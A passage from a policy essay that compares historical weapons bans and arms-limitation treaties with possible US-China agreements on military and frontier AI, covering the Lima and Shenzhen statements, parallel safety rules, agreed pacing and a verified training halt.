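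The right number of members depends on the problem. Barrett (1999), in *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without an outside enforcer, but "small" can mean anything from fewer than three to at least 200. Barrett later showed that, under slightly weaker assumptions about rationality than usual, countries would often do better with a shallow treaty that everyone joins than with a deep one among a few. For example, 195 equal polluters that each cut emissions by 2% reduce total emissions by more than three that each cut by half.

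That arithmetic applies poorly to AI at present, because two countries do most of the dangerous work. A two-power agreement is also easier to enforce in one respect, because a state that responds to cheating by withdrawing its own cooperation hurts only the cheat. In a treaty among 195 states, the same response would also hurt those that complied.

But governments' willingness to accept limits is not random. Many states that build no advanced AI could accept a strict ban and give up almost nothing, so adding them would not make a treaty shallower. Washington and Beijing have the most to give up, and the less willing of the two would still determine how strict the treaty could be. If they left other countries out, a deeper limit would let a third country gain more by ignoring it. The two powers would then want to include at least the countries that could catch up, and each of those would want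 something in return.

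## Why rivals mostly ban weapons they do not need

Even the less willing of two rivals will accept a total ban on a weapon it doesn't want. Critics of bright lines think this explains most successful weapons bans. In their view, governments first decide a weapon isn't worth having and then sign a treaty against it, so the treaty changes very little.

A weapon may not be worth having if it adds little to an army's power or if another weapon does the same job. It may also endanger the army that uses it, as a contagious disease would.

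*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) comes closest to a general theory. It compares attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times to the present, and finds that states weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, and that military value usually matters more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, yet the great powers outlawed gas and kept their nuclear weapons. In the twelfth century the Church forbade Christians to use crossbows against each other. But a crossbow let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight, and within a few decades it was widely used.

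Scharre and Lamberth think states sometimes give up useful weapons as well as useless ones. Gas has military value because even the threat of it makes soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their breathing and spoil their aim. Most armies still refrain from using it, partly because the enemy could use it against them. A state can therefore gain from a ban on a useful weapon if its rival gives up the weapon too. They add that a ban needs clear terms and some way to see whether others are complying, and that it works better with few parties.

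### What a free ban looks like

Whether a ban made a state give anything up is judged more fairly by what the state had, was building or planned to build just before it signed than by hindsight. Once a ban has succeeded, it is easy to claim that nobody wanted the weapon. A state gives up nothing if it had no such weapon and no plans for one, or if it had already abandoned the weapon for its own reasons. This test measures an agreement's depth, as defined earlier, on the day it was signed.

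The test can mislead if a state cancels a programme because negotiations are under way, which makes the ban appear to require no sacrifice. It can also mislead if a state hides its plans. The table applies the test to six treaties that people often cite as precedents for AI.

| Treaty | What it bans | What the main powers were doing just before | Cost at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests in Antarctica | Running research stations, often with naval help | Almost none |
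| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Nuclear weapons in orbit, military bases on the Moon | The Soviet Union was testing a missile that flew part of an orbit | Almost none, since the missile stayed legal |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons fixed to the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone | Putting missiles in submarines | Almost none |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | The United States was destroying its stocks, the Soviet Union was expanding its programme | None for the United States, high for the Soviet Union if it had complied |
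| Environmental modification convention (1977) | Hostile changes to the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | The United States had stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972 | Little |
| Blinding laser protocol (1995) | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | The US Army was about to buy a laser that could blind, and a Chinese company was advertising one | Small but real |

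Antarctica fits the critics' argument best. The continent is far from any likely target, and neither superpower needed a base there, although the US Navy trained about 4,700 men there in 1946–47 and an Argentine party fired over the heads of a British one in 1952. The Antarctic Treaty lets its members inspect each other's stations at any time. Governments that reject such access elsewhere could accept it in Antarctica because inspectors would learn almost nothing of military value.

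The negotiators of the space treaty left room for the one weapon that a party wanted, a Soviet missile that would enter orbit and come down on its target before completing a circuit. American officers had studied a Moon base in the late 1950s, but their government shelved the idea. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to maintain than a missile on the ground, and by 1963 both superpowers had said that they did not intend to station nuclear weapons in space. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara disclosed the Soviet missile in November 1967 and said that it didn't breach the treaty. Moscow deployed it two years later.

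The Seabed Treaty shows how negotiators can remove the parts of a proposal that would make either side give up something it needs. The first Soviet draft, in 1969, would have banned all military use of the seabed. The United States objected, partly because it had devices there to listen for Soviet submarines. The two sides agreed to ban only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the seabed. This meant giving up little, because a missile fixed to the sea floor is much like one on a submarine, except that it cannot move. A State Department history describes a "spirited" debate among American agencies about whether even this treaty was worth having.

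The United States used cloud seeding as a weapon from 1967 to 1972, when its aircraft tried to lengthen the monsoon over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North Vietnamese supply route, to turn its roads to mud. Nobody could show how much extra rain the flights caused. The 1977 convention came five years after they ended, and it bans only the hostile use of such methods, not research. Its threshold is also a matter of degree, so it isn't a bright line.

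#### Blinding lasers

The laser protocol is the most popular precedent among campaigners against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents it as a model for banning such weapons before armies field them. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof disagrees in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She lists twelve conditions, drawn from her own historical study and one by Sean Watts, that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed.

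Blinding lasers met most of these conditions. Armies could get much the same effect from a laser that dazzles for a few minutes, and the protocol doesn't cover a laser that blinds by accident while guiding a bomb. Governments also understood what the weapon did, so they knew what they were giving up. Crootof thinks only one of the conditions, public campaigning, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies already use some of these weapons, no agreed definition separates those from the ones campaigners fear, and nothing else works as well where a person would die or react too slowly. Human Rights Watch replies that the weapons' power to transform war makes a ban more urgent. Crootof answers that urgency doesn't make states more willing to give them up.

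Still, the laser ban meant that the United States and China each gave up a weapon they had built. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser in October 1995, the same month that negotiators adopted the protocol. Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes from two or three kilometres away, and reportedly stopped making it a few years later. The loss was small because both countries had other ways to do the same job.

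### Nixon and the germs

The biological weapons ban seems at first to be another ban on weapons that nobody needed. The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War, but with little thought about their purpose. President Richard Nixon complained in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that nobody had reviewed the policy in over 15 years.

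His Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review that spring. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the official papers, Laird also told his staff to stop using the label "CBW" because it lumped two separate programmes together. This distinction helped make the decision possible, because officials wanted to keep enough chemical weapons to retaliate against a gas attack and could now consider biological weapons separately.

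On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited further research to defence. He warned publicly that such weapons could have uncontrollable effects and cause global epidemics, but he privately told a speechwriter that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Germs also take days to disable an enemy, and their effectiveness depends on the weather, so commanders had little use for them in battle.

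The possibility that germ weapons would work gave Washington another reason to reject them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who pressed the administration to give them up, argued that effective germ weapons would give poor countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. A country with thousands of nuclear weapons had nothing to gain from developing that option for everyone else. The weapons Nixon gave up added little to American power, but they were not simply useless, because they might have made other countries much more powerful.

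Britain had already proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons. Moscow at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped that demand in 1971. The United States destroyed its biological weapons stocks in 1971 and 1972, so it had almost nothing left to give up when it signed the convention on 10 April 1972.

### The secret Soviet programme

The British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention had included a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the text that Washington and Moscow negotiated contained neither. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

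At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research and production sites and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. Some factories were kept ready to make thousands of tons of germ agents within a year if war seemed likely. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

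The official records of the decision are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructs it largely from interviews with scientists who worked in the programme but weren't senior enough to know its full purpose. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a scientific adviser to the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. The quotation may not be genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed named him as the programme's most influential advocate.

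Soviet generals were receptive to Ovchinnikov because they tried to match almost any new American military technology and already had a biological programme, dating from 1928, to build on. They also thought they could keep the new programme secret.

The Soviet government doesn't seem to have believed that Nixon had really stopped. In August 1972 its health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were being converted for cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. American agencies may have encouraged this suspicion. The FBI and the US Army had been misleading Soviet intelligence through a double agent, and after Nixon's announcement they had him report that a covert American programme continued. The White House found out in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg calls the scheme incomprehensibly foolish, but he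 found no mention of it in the later Soviet documents he obtained, so nobody knows whether it influenced the decision.

No one outside Russia knows exactly how Moscow meant to use its biological weapons, either. Many of the scientists thought China was the target, because its army could draw on a much larger population. Zilinskas describes how smallpox or plague might have killed Americans who had survived a nuclear war. But Leitenberg says the delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and that the likely targets were in Europe.

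The secret came out because the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British officials then pressed President Mikhail Gorbachev as many as fifteen times to end the programme. He repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. Russia promised that year to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but kept them closed.

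The Soviet case doesn't fit the critics' argument well. The government signed a total ban while planning a huge expansion, and complying would have required a major sacrifice. The critics can revise their argument to say that states sign bans that require no sacrifice or that they expect to break in secret. This version fits the facts, but it makes a signature even weaker evidence of restraint.

The ban may even have made the Soviet weapons more valuable. A country that believes nobody has germ weapons is less likely to stockpile vaccines against them, so a surprise attack would do more damage. Coe and Vaynman's work on inspections would predict this, since a hidden weapon matters most when the other side has none.

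### What the six cases cannot prove

Most of the six treaties banned weapons that the signatories had little need for when they signed, but this doesn't show that the lack of need made agreement possible. Suppose governments propose 100 bans, 90 on weapons they don't need and 10 on weapons they do, and one in five of each kind succeeds. Of the 20 resulting treaties, 18 would ban unneeded weapons, even though need had no effect on which bans succeeded. To show that need matters, one also has to know how often proposed bans on unneeded weapons fail and how often proposed bans on needed weapons succeed.

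Scharre and Lamberth make a stronger case because they include limits that failed. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines and on bombing cities collapsed in wartime, and both were very useful militarily. But those limits were also complicated, allowing some uses and forbidding others, so their failure could equally support Schelling's argument for simple rules, and historical cases seldom show which explanation is right.

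The most striking counterexample is Japan. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers had carried firearms before the Tokugawa government let the weapons almost disappear for 250 years. The shoguns had just unified the country, and they controlled the gunsmiths and paid them whether they made guns or not. Because Japan had no strong rival when it gave up this useful weapon, its case is weak evidence of what rivals will do.

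Analysts can also argue in a circle by calling a weapon useless because armies don't use it, when the ban may be the reason they don't. Scharre and Lamberth partly avoid this by asking what a weapon could do in battle. That is easier to judge for gas, which armies have used, than for blinding lasers, which no state is known to have used in war.

### What Lima and Shenzhen cost

The Lima statement did not require the United States to give up anything it had planned. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that the country's 2022 nuclear policy already required a human in the loop, and that a presidential memorandum issued a month before the summit forbade using AI to bypass the procedures for launching nuclear weapons.

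How much China gives up is less certain. It doesn't appear to have published a similar rule about AI, but its defence white papers place its nuclear forces under the direct command of the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, which Xi chairs. Letting a machine launch missiles by itself would take that authority away from him. China may still have wanted to keep the option of automated launch, because it has been building early-warning systems that would let it fire before incoming missiles land, and firing that early leaves very little time to decide.

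Beijing had refused a similar agreement in 2023, even though it would probably have had to give up little. Lawfare suggested that Chinese officials may have valued the idea less because a rival proposed it and was offering nothing new in return. Other governments were also an obstacle. In February 2023 the United States published a draft declaration on military AI that included human control of nuclear weapons, but it removed the passage before issuing the final version in November because some governments were not ready to endorse it. So a ban can fail even when it requires countries to give up little, and critics overstate their case when they say that rivals accept any ban they can agree to without giving anything up.

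How much the Shenzhen understanding restricts the American and Chinese militaries depends on what it means for a human to be "involved". If it means only that an officer orders the operation, both already comply. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve each target. China told a UN meeting in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that almost no real weapon would qualify.

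Recent fighting supports this reading. The US military used AI more extensively against Iran in 2026 than in any previous war, according to *Could military AI use be on the agenda when Chinese and US leaders meet?* (Wang, 2026). Its Maven system analysed data from many sources and recommended possible operations. An army could still do all of this under the Shenzhen understanding, as long as a person acted on the recommendations.

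Bessent said in an interview that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, Reuters reported. A critic would say that the pledge lies outside the competition because neither side gave anything up. A rule requiring a person to assess each target would, by contrast, slow down both armies' weapons. Neither government has said it accepts such a rule.

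### Is nuclear launch a special case?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called the Lima statement sensible but warned against treating it as a model. He wrote before the May 2026 summit that nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one" because Washington and Beijing would not willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military capability. He thought China was far less likely to accept an agreement that restricted its AI development.

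Nuclear launch is unusual because a state would gain very little by automating it, and because automating it would take power from the same people who negotiate the rule against it. Even the Soviet Union, which built a partly automatic system in the 1980s to retaliate if its leaders were dead, left the final step to officers in a bunker.

The Shenzhen understanding came six months after McGuire wrote. Under the loose reading, it does not contradict his claim about giving up advantages, even though it covers conventional war, because neither army gives up any. He would be wrong if the two governments adopted a strict version and kept to it.

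His claim also covers only military capabilities. He accepts that both countries have an interest in stopping models that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Both have already renounced such weapons, so a rule against building AI to design them would not ban anything they may lawfully do now. By the critics' own logic, the two governments should find this rule easy to agree on, although they would still have to decide which medical research it covered.

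### Why a free ban can still matter

States that agree to ban a weapon they do not want may come to want it later. Moscow gave up almost nothing by signing the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which the treaty would forbid it to place in orbit. Russia denied this, then vetoed a UN resolution that reaffirmed the rule. If the American account is right, Russia now wants to put in orbit a weapon that nobody wanted there in 1967, and the ban may not hold.

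Governments can also lose this benefit by misjudging the technology. In 1899 several powers agreed not to fire projectiles designed to spread poison gas, a weapon that hardly existed. When Germany found a use for gas in 1915, it released it from canisters on the ground, which the wording didn't cover. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans work better when they describe a weapon's purpose, as the laser protocol does, than when they specify technical details. A rule that no machine may decide to launch nuclear weapons fits that conclusion better than a ban on a particular kind of software.

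Early bans are also sometimes easier to agree on because rivals do not yet know who would win an arms race. Suppose the first country to develop a new weapon would gain 4 points and the other would lose 6. If each country thinks it has an even chance of being first, it expects to lose a point on average (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6), so both prefer a ban. Once one country has the weapon, it prefers to keep it. Early on, fewer officers and companies also depend on the weapon for their careers and profits.

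The chance to agree on a ban ends sooner if one country is confident of winning the race. With these payoffs, a government prefers to race once it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%. At 80%, it expects to gain 2 points. A government that believes it is "leading by a lot", as Trump put it, may therefore reject a ban on a weapon that doesn't exist yet, while its rival would gladly sign. A ban on automating nuclear launch avoids this problem because a country gains very little by automating first.

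The Soviet programme gives some support to the defenders of bans on weapons that states don't need, because it shows that a weapon one government has sensibly abandoned may still tempt another. Moscow was tempted partly by ambitious scientists and false beliefs about its rival, and either could lead a government to pursue a form of military AI that made little strategic sense. But the convention didn't stop the Soviet programme, so a government that signs a ban because it sees no use for the weapon still has to find out whether its rival agrees.

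## When rivals accepted costly limits, and what more they could agree on AI

Rival powers have sometimes agreed to limit or give up weapons they wanted. Britain, Japan and the United States limited their battleships in 1922. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 and agreed in 1987 to destroy a class of missiles. In 1993, most of the world's governments agreed to get rid of chemical weapons. So rivals can agree on more than bans on weapons they don't want. Whether the United States and China could do the same for AI depends on what made these treaties possible.

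### Battleships

After the First World War, the three main naval powers were building or planning a new generation of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted the navies to scrap. The historian John Maurer recounts in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that the delegates had expected a welcoming speech.

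Three months later they signed a treaty, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 315,000 tons, with smaller limits for France and Italy, and stopped most new construction for ten years. Japan had planned a fleet of 16 modern capital ships but kept only ten, most of them older. President Warren Harding had badly wanted six new battlecruisers. His navy turned two into aircraft carriers and scrapped the rest.

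The powers relied on spies instead of inspectors, and each government told the others the size of every new capital ship and the date work on it began.

All three countries were in a slump. British output fell by 9.7% in 1921, and Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915, to almost a third of national spending. The United States could best afford to keep building, and Harding told a journalist that it would race if the others refused to stop. But Congress had voted overwhelmingly for talks to cut naval spending, so he might not have got the money.

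Japan's naval officials considered 70% of American strength "absolutely mandatory" but settled for 60% in exchange for a promise that the United States and Britain would not expand their bases in much of the western Pacific. Hughes could easily make that promise because he thought Congress would never pay for the bases.

Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that arms control mostly ratifies decisions governments have already made. He quotes Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saying he had no chance of building his planned fleet and wanted to drop the plan. But a government that would like to stop building may continue as long as its rivals do. Katō's officials warned him that a far more intense race would follow if the conference failed. Costlow also argues that the Washington Naval Treaty helped leave Britain and America too weak to deter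 Japan in the 1930s. The treaty could not have had that effect if it had changed nothing.

The powers soon competed in ships that the treaty did not limit, especially cruisers. The treaty also encouraged them to build aircraft carriers, because they had used most of their battleship allowance but little of their carrier allowance (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022, *The Washington Naval Treaty*). Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was ending the treaty, which expired two years later.

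### Missile defences

In the 1960s both superpowers began building defences against nuclear missiles. An effective defence would weaken the other side's ability to retaliate, so the other side would probably build more missiles to overwhelm it. By 1972 the United States had also lost the nuclear superiority it held a decade earlier, as the Carnegie Endowment (2018) noted when introducing James Cameron's history of the period.

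The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let each side defend two areas with up to 100 interceptor missiles each, and a protocol in 1974 cut this to one area. The State Department (1972) told President Nixon that the original treaty required the United States to abandon a site under construction in Montana. The treaty also banned the development of missile defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each government used its own satellites and other equipment to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what it was doing.

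This agreement, too, depended on a trade. Moscow wanted to limit only defences, but Washington insisted on at least starting to limit offensive missiles, so they signed agreements covering both on the same day.

In the short run Washington gave up little that it was willing to fund. Congress refused to pay for a site to protect the capital, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, and soon voted to close the one remaining site, in North Dakota. Washington's larger sacrifice was promising not to build a national missile defence later. By 2001 President George W. Bush wanted one, to stop missiles from smaller hostile states. He gave the required six months' notice, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Russia abandoned START II, a treaty to cut nuclear arsenals, the next day, partly in response, according to NTI, an American nuclear security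 organisation.

### Medium-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban was a bright line because even one such missile violated it. It also required both sides to destroy modern weapons they had already deployed. The United States eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* notes that the superpowers had never before abolished a whole category of nuclear weapons or accepted such extensive inspections.

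The Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its territory for decades. By July 1987 it had agreed in principle to let Americans visit its missile facilities and watch it destroy the weapons, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Costlow attributes the breakthrough to Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power, because the American approach had changed little since 1983. Both countries kept missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover.

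The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. From at least 2013 the United States complained that Russia was violating it, and in October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw. He also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records. Russia said it would not deploy intermediate-range missiles unless the United States did, but dropped that promise in August 2025, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

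### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The United States had about 28,000 tonnes and finished destroying its declared stock in 2023. The convention also ruled out retaliating with gas, an option American officials had insisted on keeping in 1969.

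By 1993 the sacrifice had become easier. The Cold War was over and much of the American stock was obsolete. In 1985 Congress had ordered the army to destroy the older weapons, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow had agreed to stop production and make deep cuts.

The inspections went further than those in the other three treaties because they covered private industry. International inspectors visit commercial chemical plants and watch governments destroy their stocks. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, though none appears to have done so. American chemical companies supported the convention and helped design inspections that would protect their trade secrets.

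The Chemical Weapons Convention remains in force in 2026 with 193 members, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining and Britain accused Russia of a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. China and the United States are both members and already let foreign inspectors into their chemical plants. Neither can claim that it never opens private companies to foreign inspectors, although an AI laboratory would reveal much more about a country's military strength than a chemical plant does.

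### Which conditions hold between Washington and Beijing

| | Battleships | Missile defences | Medium-range missiles | Chemical weapons | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could rivals check? | Yes, from outside | Yes, by satellite | Yes, with inspectors | Mostly, with inspectors | Large data centres, but not small research projects |
| Was the weapon a burden? | Yes, on all three budgets | Yes, for Congress | Yes, for Gorbachev | Yes, much of it was obsolete | No, both governments expect AI to make them richer |
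| What could they still build? | Cruisers and some carriers | More nuclear warheads | Missiles on ships and aircraft | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Depends on the limit |
| Who wanted a deal? | Congress and cost-conscious leaders | Both governments | Reagan and Gorbachev | Both governments | Some companies and experts, but neither president has proposed one |

The biggest difference between limiting battleships and limiting AI is economic. Battleships cost taxpayers money and earned nothing, so a treaty let governments spend less. AI may increase a country's income as well as its power, and private companies pay for much of its development, so a government that limited it would save little and could lose a lot of economic growth.

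America's lead in AI is less of an obstacle to an agreement than it seems. In 1921 the United States proposed to stop the naval arms race, even though it was the country best placed to win. But Harding was under pressure from a Congress that didn't want to pay for more warships, while Trump treats America's lead in AI as a reason to keep going.

Maurer doubts that China would agree to limits as Britain and Japan did, because it has no free press or peace movement to push its leaders towards them. He was writing about nuclear weapons, but the argument would apply to AI too. But the Soviet Union had no free press in 1972 and still accepted limits on missile defences. Xi could likewise decide that a limit served the Communist Party, though he has not said so in public.

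### Sharing tests and writing rules in parallel

Some proposals for AI would require neither government to give anything up. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that American and Chinese government experts meet regularly and compare how they test models for dangers such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The agenda would exclude chip exports, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to restrict its open-source models.

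Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, suggests that the United States and China discuss how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness before release. He would not have them share their techniques for extracting sensitive data, or specialist knowledge of fields like biology. He thinks China is more ready for this conversation than it was in 2024, because the Shanghai AI Lab has since developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

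Such talks can still fail if the wrong people attend, as the official dialogue in Geneva did in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that this might happen again in 2026, because Beijing was rumoured to be considering sending Cai Qi to the first meeting. Cai is one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders and would bring authority but not technical knowledge.

MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines may follow, but only once such exchanges have built some trust. So far, however, endorsing a prohibition has proved easier than holding a technical discussion. Biden and Xi issued the Lima statement only six months after their officials' failed meeting in Geneva. This was partly because, by MacCarthy and Schonander's own account, each government already wanted humans to control its nuclear weapons, so the two sides had to negotiate only when and how to say so.

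Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make the rules it thought necessary for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would then compare what they had learned. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. He also thinks Washington could learn from how China registers and tests models, without copying its censorship.

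Parallel rules work when a precaution is worth taking alone. Suppose a country loses 0.5 points by adopting a new safety test that cuts its risk of losing control of AI from 10% to 5%. If losing control would mean a loss of 20 points, the test prevents an average loss of one point, so the country should adopt it even if its rival does not. Delaying a new model by six months might reduce the risk by as much. But if the delay gave the rival a lead worth 2 points, the country would wait only if its rival waited too.

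Some parallel regulation already exists. China has spent four years building its system, and in 2026 the Trump administration began vetting advanced American models before release. But the Center for American Progress reports that the administration has kept its rules secret. That weakens one of the main benefits Sheehan hopes for, that each government would see the other taking precautions and stop assuming the worst.

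### Agreeing to slow down

The United States and China could agree to delays in AI development that neither would accept alone. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss how they might slow development of the most advanced AI if people began to lose control of it, but it did not ask either to pause immediately.

The think tank wanted that month's talks to produce a hotline, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group with a date for its next meeting, a pledge to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The governments agreed to an incident channel and to another exchange by November. They do not appear to have announced the definition, the research pledge or a joint statement on AI.

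Slowing down has support inside the companies that would have to do it. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Anthropic said it wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible. Neither company has formally paused on its own, as one would expect of a firm that would slow down only when its rivals did.

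The letter did not explain how pacing would work, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in it. Reuters reported that Washington had instead suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to police themselves and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. The two governments also distrust each other's motives. Washington accuses Chinese laboratories of copying American models, and Beijing sees American limits on chip sales as an attempt to hold China back.

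Those chips are also the most obvious thing Washington could offer. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because it got something it wanted, but Singer, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander all reject trading chips for safety. Sheehan argues that a country won't do serious safety work as a concession. He is probably right about research, which depends on effort that outsiders can't easily judge. A slowdown would depend less on willing effort if inspectors could measure it at data centres, so refusing to trade chips for one may remove Beijing's best reason to agree.

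### A verified halt

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would require much more. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the agreement would bar developers from training new models even at that scale.

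Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities where inspectors had continuous access. Governments would also ban research into better training methods. The drafters consider the ban necessary because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the limit could achieve what would have taken 81 times as much computing power at the start.

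The halt might last for decades. The drafters acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that both countries would lose useful technology, and that inspections could expose secrets. They also think an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably gain only a couple of years before another country caught up. Members would therefore have to enforce the halt worldwide, first with sanctions and export controls and, if those failed, by disrupting other countries' projects.

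Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it, though they did not endorse this treaty. The treaty's drafters accept that governments lack the political will for it and suggest starting with smaller steps. The four earlier treaties also left each side other ways to compete militarily. Under a halt, countries could still use existing models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but none could legally pursue a more powerful general AI.

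### When a limit should end

Governments may be more willing to accept a strict limit if they know how it could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none that defined when its purpose would be fulfilled and it could end. They mostly specified how an unhappy member could leave.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement to cap training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He is wary of relaxing the cap simply because no serious accidents have happened, since the safety of permitted systems is little evidence that more powerful ones would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep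 the cap could also cause an accident deliberately.

Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest builders have finished a large AI data centre in about that time, so a member that saw an outsider starting one could leave the agreement before the centre opened. But short notice would also help a member that wanted to race, because it could prepare in secret and leave its rival only four months to respond. The naval treaty required two years' notice.

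A ban on letting machines decide to launch nuclear weapons avoids most of this bargaining, because neither government has much reason to want it lifted. Finke thinks limits on specific abilities, such as self-replication, might not need conditions for relaxing them either, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to define those abilities.

### Easier and harder than a ban

Parallel rules are easier than any prohibition because neither government needs the other's consent. Technical exchange is harder than a statement like Lima's because it requires continuing work. It is still easier than a ban on self-replication or self-improvement, because officials can compare tests without agreeing on exactly which abilities to forbid, and either side can stop talking if it thinks it is revealing too much.

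Agreed pacing is harder than a ban that requires little sacrifice, because a government would have to hold back a system it wanted. It might still be easier than a strict ban on unapproved self-improvement. If the two countries paced development by limiting very large training runs, they could look for violations at large data centres, while a small team improving AI in secret might need only a few chips. A verified halt is the hardest, because governments would have to find those small teams as well as the large data centres, in every country that could build advanced AI.

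## What a small agreement costs in negotiating time and bargaining power

Washington and Beijing could not negotiate all of these proposals at once. Each government has limited diplomatic capital, meaning the leaders' attention, negotiating time, bargaining chips and domestic support available for making agreements. If a small deal uses too much of that capital, a larger one may become harder to reach.

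### What a small deal uses up

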